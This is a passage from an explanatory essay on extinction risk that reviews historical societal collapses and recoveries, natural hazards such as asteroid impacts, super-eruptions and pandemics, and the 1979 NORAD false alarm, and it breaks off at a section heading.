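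The limit is still useful as a baseline. If a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions must have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times if the limit for the genus is right. A 14-fold increase is conceivable for a disease that would once have died out in one valley, though medicine and quarantine reduce the danger. An 870-fold increase would need a much better explanation. If modern conditions have more than doubled a risk, they account for most of it.

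To show how a new threat could exceed the limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. The team then supposes that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause human extinction through nuclear winter. With Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction that year was:

1/3 × 0.001 = 1 in 3,000

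This risk is more than four times the strictest limit on natural extinction and more than 250 times the limit for the genus. But the comparison depends on the 0.1%, which is an assumption. With Kennedy's lower odds, the risk exceeds the strictest limit only if more than about 0.02% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. RAND's researchers, who could find no plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone, might well choose a lower figure.

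The year of the crisis, 1962, was also exceptional. If the risk was 1 in 3,000 that year and zero in every other year since 1945, the average is about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below every limit in the first table except the one for the genus.

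## How have societies recovered from collapse, and when did they fail to?

Hundreds of states have fallen in the past 5,000 years, and some populations have lost at least half their members within a few generations. None of these disasters came close to ending humanity, but they left evidence of what people did when their governments, cities or food supplies failed. A few communities disappeared, usually without any enemy intending it.

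### A state, a population and a people

"Collapse" can mean that a state's government falls apart or loses its independence, that a population shrinks because deaths and departures outnumber births and arrivals, or that a people dies out. In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of collapse since the origin of our species, Kemp (2025) uses "societal collapse" only for cases in which government, economy and population all fail together, fairly quickly and for a long time. Most states that ended did not go through a societal collapse in this sense.

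| Case | State | Population | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt after the Old Kingdom, about 2200 BC | The pharaoh lost power to provincial governors | Little evidence of mass death | Survived |
| Western Roman Empire | Broke up into kingdoms | The city of Rome shrank from about a million to 30,000 | Survived |
| Europe in the Black Death | Most states survived | Fell by up to half | Survived |
| Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi | Its ruling priests disappeared | The city emptied within about two centuries of its peak | Survived elsewhere |
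| Norse Greenland | The Norwegian crown, which ruled it, survived | Fell to zero | The community vanished, but the Norse lived on elsewhere |

Cahokia had 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants around 1,000 years ago. Nobody rebuilt it after it collapsed, but Kemp notes that much of its culture continued for centuries in other Native American communities. The Inca Empire fell too, but about 10 million people still speak its language, Quechua.

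Archaeologists can easily mistake a migration for mass death, because people who leave a city for the countryside leave few traces there. Written sources are biased toward the views of the rich, who employed most of the writers. One Egyptian governor's tomb inscription describes a famine in which people ate their own children, but archaeologists have found little sign of a famine that severe. Ordinary Egyptians' graves became richer after the Old Kingdom fell.

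### How long states last

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues asked whether states become more likely to end as they age. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. Among states that reached a given age, it measures the share that ended soon afterwards. If 200 states lasted a century and 10 of those ended in the next decade, the risk at that age would be 5% per decade.

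The team applied this to 324 premodern states. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the risk of collapse rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. By contrast, an adult human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and never levels off enough for anyone to live to 300. A commentary on the website Resilience reports that the team found a similar pattern in a second database of 291 political units.

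According to Kemp (2024) in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an earlier study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer sample is much larger, but part of the rise in risk with age may come from gaps in the record. A kingdom that fell after five years was less likely to leave inscriptions or coins than one that lasted two centuries. If historians have missed many short-lived states, young states were in more danger than the data show.

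Even if no state had any special source of strength, a few would last a very long time by chance. Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years. If every state had a constant 1 in 326 chance of ending each year, about 5% would last at least 1,000 years, as the Byzantine Empire did. *Cliopatria*, a database of political units since 3400 BC, also shows that most large ones lasted only a few centuries.

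We can learn little from these figures about how often peoples die out. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the dataset, warns that the data do not separate disastrous collapses from conquests, changes of ruling family or reforms of government. Even the stricter version of the dataset counts a state as finished once it has lost its independence for more than 25 years. Chinese dynasties seldom lasted longer than about 300 years, but the Chinese population outlived all of them.

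Scheffer and colleagues suggest that similar shocks may have such different results because environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity weaken some states before a drought or invasion brings them down. Some direct evidence for this comes from the Pueblo societies of the south-western United States, where year-by-year construction and climate records cover eight centuries. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) found signs of declining resilience before four of the five major social transformations it examined there. Many Pueblo people left the region in the thirteenth century, and their descendants still live in New Mexico and Arizona.

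### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Populations are a better guide to survival than states, and they existed long before governments. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. There were no censuses for most of that time, so the team used radiocarbon dates from charcoal, bones and other remains. If many remains date from one century and few from the next, the population may have fallen.

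The team added up the dates for each region and fitted a curve of steady growth. A downturn was a period when the evidence of human activity fell well below that curve. The researchers then took three values: b at the start of the downturn, x at its lowest point and e at its end. From these they calculated two scores:

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

recovery = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

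If activity fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 90, the resistance score would be 0.43 and the recovery score, which the study calls resilience, would be 0.6. A recovery score of 1 means a full return to the starting level, and 0 means no recovery.

The median recovery score was 0.64. For the 86% of populations that ended below their starting level, that score means regaining nearly four-fifths of what they had lost. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 downturns lasted longer than 500. Populations usually regained most of their losses, but most people alive at the start of a decline would not have lived to see it end.

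Some of that recovery follows from how a downturn was defined, since it ended only when activity returned to the expected range. Radiocarbon dates, like stone tools, also seldom show whether the original families rebuilt or newcomers replaced them.

The study mainly found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered faster. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people with most other ways of life. Riris and colleagues speculate that in a crisis, people learn about their land and strengthen the networks they use to share knowledge.

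There are two reasons to be cautious about this correlation. The first is that the team measured frequency by dividing the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the current one. By that formula, a region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 400. Brief downturns therefore count as frequent, and they also have less time to become deep, so some of the correlation may come from the formula itself.

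The study also has a selection problem, because a region can have an eighth downturn only if people still lived there, or had returned, after the seventh. Regions with many past downturns will therefore look resilient even if their inhabitants learned nothing from them. The study is good evidence that people often recovered from severe declines, but weaker evidence that the declines made them more resilient.

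### The eastern Mediterranean after 1200 BC

Around 1200 BC, a network of trading states from Greece to Mesopotamia broke down amid drought, earthquakes, famine, disease and invasion. *Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline, 2024) compares the fates of eight societies. The Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey and the palace states of Mycenaean Greece came to an end. Assyria and Babylonia kept their institutions. But they took centuries to regain their former importance, according to Science News (*‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*). Egypt survived but never recovered its old power.

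The Phoenicians, who lived in coastal cities in what is now mainly Lebanon, did better after the collapse than before it. Raiders had sacked the ports that used to dominate sea trade, so Phoenician sailors took over the routes and exchanged purple dye and other goods for metals from as far away as Spain. In Cyprus, people founded new towns after silt filled once-busy harbours, and bronze workers there helped to develop an iron industry. *First evidence of bronze production in the Iron Age I southern Levant* identifies the copper producers of the Arabah Valley, between modern Israel and Jordan, as another group that gained from the collapse.

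Greece fared much worse. In *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, Murray (2017) estimates that the population fell by about 40–60% between the late thirteenth and late eleventh centuries BC and then grew steadily. The evidence is poor. A survey of one part of southern Greece found 27 sites from the late Bronze Age and only one definite site from the early Iron Age, but pottery from the later period is hard to find and identify. In *Early Iron Age Economies*, Lemos accepts that the population declined but doubts that anyone can reliably estimate by how much.

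The survivors did not try to restore the palaces, which had controlled much of the economy, and households took over more of the work. They kept grain, oil and wine in large jars, wove their own cloth, and raised several kinds of animal alongside barley, beans and figs. Many Cretans moved from the coast to hilltops that were easier to defend. Lemos finds that recovery was especially fast where the palaces had had less control, perhaps because people there were already used to managing for themselves. Tiryns was an exception, a former palace centre that grew after the collapse.

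The Greeks also lost writing for some 400 years. Their script, Linear B, had served mainly for palace accounts, and it disappeared along with the scribes who kept them. Greeks began writing again when they adapted the alphabet that Phoenician traders used.

### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed up to half of the population within a few years. According to the publisher Oxbow Books, it left the political map broadly intact. Kings kept collecting taxes and fighting wars, and towns replaced dead officials.

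One reason is that the plague killed people without damaging what the survivors needed to live. If half the farmers in a village die, each survivor has twice as much land and can give up the worst fields. Total output falls, but output per person may rise. A long drought has the opposite effect, because at first it leaves everyone alive but with too little to eat.

Labourers were scarce, so survivors could demand higher pay or leave for a better employer. England passed a law in 1351 to hold wages down, with limited success. Many landowners turned grain fields into pasture because sheep needed fewer workers. Serfdom gradually declined across much of western Europe, but landlords in parts of eastern Europe eventually tightened it, so the shortage of workers did not by itself determine which institutions followed.

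The plague kept returning, and people slowly learned how to limit it. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating arrivals from infected places. Officials did not know what caused the disease, but they had noticed that it travelled with people and goods.

England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century, but the land never emptied. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) used environmental and land-use records to show that even a remote upland in the north of Ireland remained in use through the climate swings of the last millennium.

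### Disease and violence in the Americas

The peoples of the Americas suffered a far greater loss after Europeans arrived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Koch and colleagues that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population. The percentage depends on how many people lived there before, and nobody counted them. If six million survived, for example, an original population of 60 million would mean a 90% loss, while one of 30 million would mean 80%.

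Five successive epidemics that each killed 37% of the population would together kill about nine people in ten if the population did not recover in between, so no single epidemic had to be that deadly. Smallpox, measles and influenza arrived separately, and few people had immunity to any of them.

With rare exceptions, nobody planned these epidemics, but Europeans did plan the wars, slave raids, forced labour and land seizures that came with them. It is hard to separate the deaths from each cause because each made the other worse. People fleeing an army or working in a mine had less food and more contact with disease, and a village full of sick people could not plant crops or defend itself.

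Conquest also denied survivors the advantage of more land per person, which European peasants had after the Black Death. Disease left the land intact, but colonists took much of it.

Most colonists wanted land and labour rather than the death of every Indigenous person, so by the strict definition they were indifferent agents. But some did aim at extermination. In 1851 California's first governor told the legislature to expect a war of extermination against Native people, and militias killed thousands, though many Native Californian peoples survive.

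Survivors elsewhere rebuilt in new ways. In the Carolinas, refugees from many shattered communities joined the Catawba. Navajo families built a new economy around sheep that the Spanish had brought, and peoples of the Great Plains learned to hunt bison on horseback. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and wheat and kept much of their territory independent of Spain.

Other peoples did not recover. The Beothuk of Newfoundland were a small group who depended on fish and seals from the coast. As European settlers occupied the harbours and salmon rivers, the Beothuk retreated inland, where there was less to eat. Hunger, tuberculosis and violent clashes reduced their numbers, and the last known member, Shanawdithit, died in 1829. Some Beothuk may have descendants among neighbouring peoples, but their own community did not survive.

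### Rapa Nui, a famous collapse that probably never happened

For decades, writers have used Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, as a warning about humanity's future. In the familiar account, the islanders cut down their trees to support a population of about 15,000 and the building of giant statues, then suffered famine, war and cannibalism in the 1600s. By this account, only 10–20% of the population was left when Europeans arrived in 1722.

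Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) tested this account in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, using DNA from 15 islanders who lived after the supposed collapse but probably before the disasters of the 1860s. Any earlier population crash should have left traces in their genomes. The team found a small effective population around the time the first settlers arrived, followed by steady growth.

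The researchers then simulated many possible histories, some with a second crash in the 1600s and some without. The simulations without one matched the DNA best, and those in which only 10–50% of the population survived did not fit. A smaller loss, of perhaps a fifth, would be much harder to detect. The islanders did lose their forest, partly to rats that had come with the first settlers, but they apparently found ways to live without it.

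The real catastrophe came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of Rapa Nui's population. International protests led to the return of a few captives, and a smallpox outbreak followed. Many of the remaining islanders left for other parts of Polynesia, and by 1877 only about 110 people remained. The epidemic was unintended, although it probably would not have happened without the raids. Even this tiny community did not die out, and today's Rapanui are the closest living relatives of the 15 people in the study.

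### Communities that vanished

Norse farmers from Iceland settled Greenland in the late tenth century and numbered perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 at their peak. The last written record of them describes a wedding in 1408, and they were gone within a few decades. Nobody knows how many died there and how many left.

As farming became harder, the Norse in Greenland ate more seals and other seafood. Riris and colleagues cite this as an adaptation that worked for a while and then made things worse, because relying on a narrow range of sea foods protected the Norse from failed harvests but left them more vulnerable as the North Atlantic cooled. European demand for their walrus ivory also fell. The Inuit, who had arrived more recently and had better equipment for hunting on and around sea ice, survived the same cold, so Greenland was still habitable even though the climate had made it harder for Norse farmers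 to live there.

Polynesian settlers disappeared from several small Pacific islands. The best-known examples are Pitcairn and Henderson, between Rapa Nui and Tahiti. Pitcairn had good stone for tools and Henderson had seabirds and turtles, but both depended on goods brought by canoe from Mangareva, a larger island several hundred kilometres away. These imports stopped after about 1450. Mangareva had lost much of its forest and may no longer have had the timber or the political stability for long voyages. When the *Bounty* mutineers landed on Pitcairn in 1790, they found carvings and stone platforms but no people.

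Tasmania is a more disputed case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, leaving a few thousand people with no outside contact. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older sites, but almost none in sites from about the last 3,000 years. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had one of the simplest toolkits on record.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to keep difficult skills alive. Most learners do slightly worse than the best teacher, but in a large group a few learners will do better by luck, and others can then copy them. In Henrich's model, a skill lasts only if the number of people learning from each other exceeds:

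N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for harder skills, and β measures how much learners vary. Maintaining a skill takes about 1,700 people if α/β is 8 and about 4,500 if it is 9. A few thousand Tasmanians could therefore have kept the easier skill and lost the harder one.

Critics reply that the toolkits of hunter-gatherers depend more on climate and food than on population size. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and wallabies gave them more food for less work. Either way, the Tasmanians survived losing these skills. They lived in complete isolation for about 10,000 years, far longer than any state has lasted. British colonisation, which began in 1803, almost destroyed them within a few decades through killings, disease and forced removal. Thousands of Tasmanians today are their descendants.

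### What helped, and where it failed

Migration saved more communities than any other response in these cases, including the Pueblo and the people of Cahokia, but it requires transport and somewhere better to go. The Beothuk moved to a place with less food, and people on a treeless island could not build large canoes. Migration can also end a community while saving its members, as may have happened in Greenland.

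Having several sources of food helps if they do not all fail for the same reason. Greek households mixed crops with livestock. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)* describes how Bronze Age farmers in central Europe responded to a colder climate by growing spelt, a hardy wheat, and millet, which grows in dry, poor soil. The Greenland Norse also added a food, but it came to dominate their diet, which exposed them to a new risk in place of the old one.

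Trade has both helped and harmed societies. It enriched the Phoenicians and sustained Pitcairn and Henderson until their trading partner failed, but it also carried the plague to Europe. Rapa Nui and Tasmania show that people can survive for centuries without trade if they can produce everything they need, which the people of Pitcairn and Henderson apparently could not.

Stored food helps people survive short shocks. In early Greece, jars and granaries could hold enough to feed a household through a failed harvest or two, but the median downturn in Riris and colleagues' study lasted about a century. In a downturn that long, stored food helps mainly by giving people time to change their way of life.

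New crops and institutions can solve longer-lasting problems, but societies adopted many of them from other people. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* links the arrival of millet in northern Greece to contact with the Eurasian steppe. The Greek alphabet came from the Phoenicians, and the Navajo got their sheep from the Spanish. However, societies don't always learn useful methods from their neighbors. The Norse in Greenland lived near the Inuit for generations but apparently never took up their hunting methods.

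### Every past collapse was regional

These disasters left most of the world unaffected, so refugees had somewhere to go and outsiders could repopulate empty land. Europeans recolonised Greenland from 1721, and the mutineers and their Polynesian companions resettled Pitcairn.

Trade and migration help when one place runs short of food and another has some to share. They would be of little use if a single cause ruined harvests everywhere at once, so recoveries from regional collapse are weak evidence of how societies would fare in that case.

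People today are also more dependent on each other. Kemp points out that wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, that most people live in cities, and that past collapses usually hit cities hardest. Even an opinion piece in Scoop that is hostile to Kemp's book agrees that past collapses were regional and that one today would be global.

Tasmania and Rapa Nui come closest to showing how survivors might manage without outside help. Their inhabitants survived in small numbers for a very long time, which is encouraging. But they already knew how to get food from the local land and sea, and those sources never all failed at once.

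## Could a natural disaster kill everyone today?

In past collapses, some other region always had a harvest, but a few natural hazards could affect the whole world at once by blocking sunlight, damaging the ozone layer, changing the climate or spreading from person to person. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates of how often most of these hazards occur. The table converts each of these estimates into a chance per century and adds other estimates where they exist.

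| Hazard | Average interval | Chance per century | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, after asteroid surveys |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | Lower after asteroid surveys |
| Super-eruption | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 | Every 17,000 years, or 1 in 170 per century |
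| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 | Every 20–30 million years |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Every 250–500 million years for any dangerous stellar explosion |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million | Included in the estimate above |

These are the chances that the event happens. The chance that it then kills everyone depends on what the initial survivors could eat and where they could go.

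### An impact like the one 66 million years ago

Some researchers think a 1 km asteroid would not even cause a global catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis about once every 15 million years. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago was larger still, at about 10 km across. Science 2.0's *Why resilient humans would survive giant asteroid impact* quotes Joseph Nuth of NASA, who puts such impacts 50 to 60 million years apart.

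Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that such an impact would threaten human extinction. In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022), Salotti expects that there would "still exist safe places on Earth to survive". But Salotti's paper is about asteroids 100 km across and has only one sentence on the smaller impact, so it helps to follow the disaster step by step.

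On the first day, everyone near the impact dies. Farther away, hot debris falls back through the atmosphere and starts fires, while earthquakes and tsunamis destroy many cities. Some places would escape the worst of this, and Salotti expects some life on the far side of the planet to survive the immediate effects even if the object is 100 km wide.

When fine dust, soot and sulphur rise above the clouds, rain cannot wash them out, and they block so much sunlight that plants and plankton stop growing. How much debris stays up there matters more than the total amount. In Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought*, the statistician Jonathan Rougier suggests that the debris from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs may have been roughly comparable to that of the Toba eruption, though with huge uncertainty. Yet Toba is not known to have wiped out any species.

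**Crop failure.** Nobody knows exactly how long the dark and cold would last. Suppose, pessimistically, that no crop grows anywhere for ten years.

The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of grain, and a person needs about 225 kg a year to get enough energy from grain alone. The stocks could therefore feed eight billion people for six months. If harvests failed for ten years and everyone shared the grain equally, it would run out more than nine years before the next harvest and everyone would starve. But the same grain could feed 400 million people for the full ten years. If fire, flooding, rot and fighting destroyed 99% of it, the rest could still feed four million people for that long. One cargo ship carrying 50,000 tonnes would hold enough to feed about 22,000 people for ten years.

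So extinction would require more than a worldwide crop failure, because people would not share the remaining food equally. Many would starve, but some of those with guarded food stores would survive. A diet of grain alone would cause serious deficiencies, so survivors would need other food. Salotti mentions several kinds that need no sunlight, including chemically made sugar and bacteria that feed on hydrogen, though both require working equipment and a source of energy.

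**Refuges.** Survivors would need heat, water and protection from other people, but not sealed bunkers. They could breathe the air outside, melt snow, burn dead trees and take tools from empty cities. This would be a great advantage over the survivors of a 100 km impact, who could not go outside to replace a broken pump.

When sunlight returned, survivors would need seeds, usable soil and enough other people to rebuild the population. Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects to pollinate them, so losing bees would not prevent a grain harvest.

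The fossil record gives Ord's view some support. Few land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived the impact, and humans are heavier than that. But humans have stored grain and fire, which those animals lacked. The main dangers to human survivors of a similar impact would be a winter that lasted longer than their food, or being split into groups so small that bad luck could wipe them out one by one.

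Salotti's expectation therefore seems more likely to be right, although one sentence in a paper about something else is weak evidence for it. The two views are also compatible, because an impact with a 10% chance of killing everyone would threaten extinction but probably leave survivors.

A 100 km asteroid would be far worse than a 10 km one because it has a thousand times the volume. Salotti describes hot rock vapour surrounding the planet, temperatures rising by up to several hundred degrees, part of the ocean boiling away, and then a winter lasting centuries. Shelters would have to supply their own air, power, spare parts and food for generations. Salotti considers extinction highly probable but not certain, and suggests in *Long term shelters to avoid humanity extinction* (2023) that people might survive underground for decades.

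### What asteroid surveys have ruled out

Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km and found none on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. Only the untracked 5% still pose a risk over that period, so the chance of such an impact falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Ord starts from a slightly lower impact rate and gets 1 in 120,000.

The search for the largest asteroids is closer to complete. Salotti lists four near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 km: Ganymed, Don Quixote, Eros and Eric. A standard formula for the number N wider than D kilometres is:

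N = 1,148 × D^(−2.354)

For D = 10, the formula gives about five. This suggests that astronomers have found nearly all of them, though the formula is too approximate to show that one is missing. The largest known asteroid with any potential to strike the Earth is 1950 DA, which is 1.3 km across. According to Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the European Space Agency calculated in 2022 that it had a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in March 2880.

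Comets are harder to rule out because many spend most of their time too far away to see. Salotti estimates that even a giant one would give less than six years' warning. But giant comets are also extremely rare visitors. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them have orbits that cross the Earth's, that each passes the Sun once every 165,000 years, and that each pass has a 2.4 in a billion chance of ending in a collision. The risk over the next 100 years is:

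1.5 × (100/165,000) × 2.4 × 10^(−9) = 2.2 × 10^(−12)

That is about 1 in 450 billion. A comet 10 km across would be a likelier threat, since smaller comets are much more common.

People might also be able to prevent an impact. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and measurably changed its orbit. The physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen calculated that six months' warning and an arsenal of nuclear devices would be enough to break up an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, according to Scientific American. Nobody has tested this, and Salotti thinks that an attempt to deflect a 100 km asteroid would probably fail.

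### Super-eruptions

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, more than 150 times as much as Pinatubo did in 1991. Hot gas and ash kill people near the volcano. The worldwide danger comes from sulphur gas, which forms, high in the atmosphere, droplets that reflect sunlight.

How much the planet cools depends on the size of those droplets, which nobody has been able to measure for a super-eruption. Smaller droplets reflect sunlight more effectively and stay up longer. Earlier estimates of the cooling ranged from 2 to 8°C. In *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024) modelled a range of droplet sizes and concluded that cooling would probably not exceed 1.5°C even after the most powerful eruptions (State of the Planet, 2024).

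Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025) suggest that the most significant effect of very large eruptions might be severe reductions in rainfall, rather than cold. But McGraw and Polvani (2025) conclude that volcanic effects on rainfall are probably modest almost everywhere, and point out that tree rings show nothing unusual after the largest eruption event of the past 6,000 years. That event was not a super-eruption, so we can't tell from the tree rings how a much larger eruption would affect rainfall.

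Even a super-eruption's size is an unreliable guide to the harm it would cause. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, measured sulphate in an Antarctic ice core. The largest deposit that could have come from the Toba super-eruption ranks only 16th in that core, although a single core may not represent the whole world well.

Estimates of how often super-eruptions happen range from one every 17,000 years to one every 1.1 million years. The shorter interval comes from *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018), which gives a plausible range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues attribute the longer interval to *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004), but that paper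 gives a minimum rate of 1.4 eruptions per million years, or one every 714,000 years. Rougier and colleagues put the 2004 paper's range at 45,000 to 714,000 years, which slightly overlaps their own.

The main reasons for the difference are:

- **Missing eruptions.** Mason and colleagues counted 42 eruptions over 36 million years. Erosion and mountain-building have probably destroyed or buried the deposits of many others. Rougier and colleagues looked only at the past 100,000 years, from which more evidence survives.
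- **Changing rates.** The 42 eruptions came in two pulses, so an average over 36 million years may not describe the present.
- **Smaller eruptions.** Rougier and colleagues had very few super-eruptions to count, so they fitted a smooth curve that also used smaller ones. They allowed for large eruptions that nobody has yet identified. If super-eruptions have a different cause from smaller eruptions, the curve could be misleading.

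The dates of recent super-eruptions support the shorter interval. Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago, and Silicon Republic's *When did the Guatemalan super-eruption occur?* (2025) reports a date of 79,500 years ago for another super-eruption, Los Chocoyos. If super-eruptions happened at random, on average once every 1.1 million years, the chance of two or more in the past 100,000 years would be about 1 in 260. The ice core also supports Rougier's curve for smaller eruptions. Wolff and colleagues found 3.4 eruptions of about magnitude 6.5 or above per thousand years, compared with Rougier's estimate of 2.75, and saw no long-term change in the rate. They did not test the curve for super-eruptions.

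If super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 12 of them, which suggests that any one is unlikely to kill everyone. If each had a 20% chance of doing so, our ancestors would have had only a 7% chance of surviving them all. People today depend more on farming and trade, so a few bad years could cause a terrible famine. But with cooling of 1.5°C, crops would still grow in many places, and it isn't obvious what would kill the last survivors.

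Nobody can stop a super-eruption, but a warning would give governments time to store food. Rougier and colleagues cite an estimate that global volcano monitoring would be worth at least ten times its cost, even if super-eruptions are as rare as previously estimated.

### Flood basalts and exploding stars

A flood basalt is a vast outpouring of lava that can continue, with interruptions, for hundreds of thousands of years. Geologists think these eruptions played a significant part in three of the five largest mass extinctions. The lava covers only one region, but its gases can warm the climate, make rain and seawater more acidic, and reduce the oxygen in the oceans.

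People would have far more time to respond to a flood basalt eruption than to an asteroid impact. They could move, breed new crops or grow food indoors. Stored food would be almost useless, however, because the damage could last longer than our species has existed. Extinction would require conditions so bad that deaths exceeded births everywhere for many generations. No flood basalt eruption is under way now, and one that began this century would probably do most of its damage much later.

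A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst would act faster. Its radiation would destroy much of the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Crops and plankton would suffer worldwide for years. A gamma-ray burst would arrive without warning, since its radiation travels at the speed of light.

But a roof or thick clothing can protect people from ultraviolet light, and ordinary glass blocks much of the most harmful part, so some people could grow food in greenhouses even if crops failed outside. An explosion close enough to make this impossible would be rarer than those in the table.

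### Natural pandemics

Pandemics are much more common than any of these disasters. *Estimated future mortality pathogens epidemic and pandemic potential* (2023) puts the chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, which would mean two or three in a typical century. The 1918 influenza pandemic was worse, killing between 1% and 5% of the world's people.

To cause human extinction, a natural disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. As in other species, a very deadly disease may run out of hosts before it spreads that far. *Transition to extinction* (Bar-Yam, 2016) presents a simple model in which this happens to an aggressive strain. A disease that also lived in animals could avoid this problem, but some of the people it reached would probably be resistant.

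*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of a natural pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance of one causing extinction. Together, these suggest that about one in a hundred pandemics on that scale would kill everyone. Ord estimates a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic in the next century.

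Such low estimates rely partly on history, since no known natural pandemic has come close to killing everyone. In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) objects that the historical record is subject to selection biases and that the risk changes over time. Pandemics from before air travel may be a poor guide to the risk today, because an aircraft could carry a deadly strain to new hosts before it ran out of nearby ones. Manheim concludes that the risk is more uncertain than earlier analysts thought, but this does not show that it is high.

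Travel may also protect people. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes an argument by Oxford researchers that frequent travel spreads mild infections, which can leave people partly immune to more dangerous ones. This would help only if a mild relative of the dangerous disease were already circulating, and a disease that had just jumped from an animal to people might not have one.

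The survey's figures suggest how much Manheim's objection could matter. If modern travel made a pandemic with a billion deaths certain this century, and one in a hundred such pandemics still caused extinction, the risk of extinction would be 1%, or 20 times the survey's estimate. The assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that a connected world could raise the risk considerably even if the last survivors were no easier to infect. They might well be harder to infect than the survey's participants assumed, because people stop travelling when a disease frightens them enough, as most international passengers did in April 2020.

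## Could an accident or a side effect of human activity kill everyone?

People have added new dangers to the natural ones, and could set off several of them without wanting anybody to die. A faulty warning system could start a nuclear war, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who classify risks by origin, count as an accident. Climate change is a side effect of billions of people using energy. A physics experiment might do harm that nobody running it had foreseen. A laboratory might also accidentally release mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet and many biologists now oppose making.

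### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the mistake to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo, published with others in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). More than 200 missiles appeared to be coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing. Officers at two other command centres noticed inconsistencies like this within a minute. By Brown's account, a conference of officers dismissed the warning in less than six.

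By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Accounts differ on how much further the response went. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, while Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Other documents from the National Security Archive indicate that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

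Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had removed any chance of a repeat. The following June, a different fault, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip, produced more false reports of missile launches, and bomber crews started their engines. Brown still trusted people to catch such errors. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, was less confident. He thought that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers or done something worse.

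Neither side in a war that began this way would be trying to end humanity. Most people would be far from any target, and their survival would depend mainly on having enough food.

### Soot, sunlight and harvests

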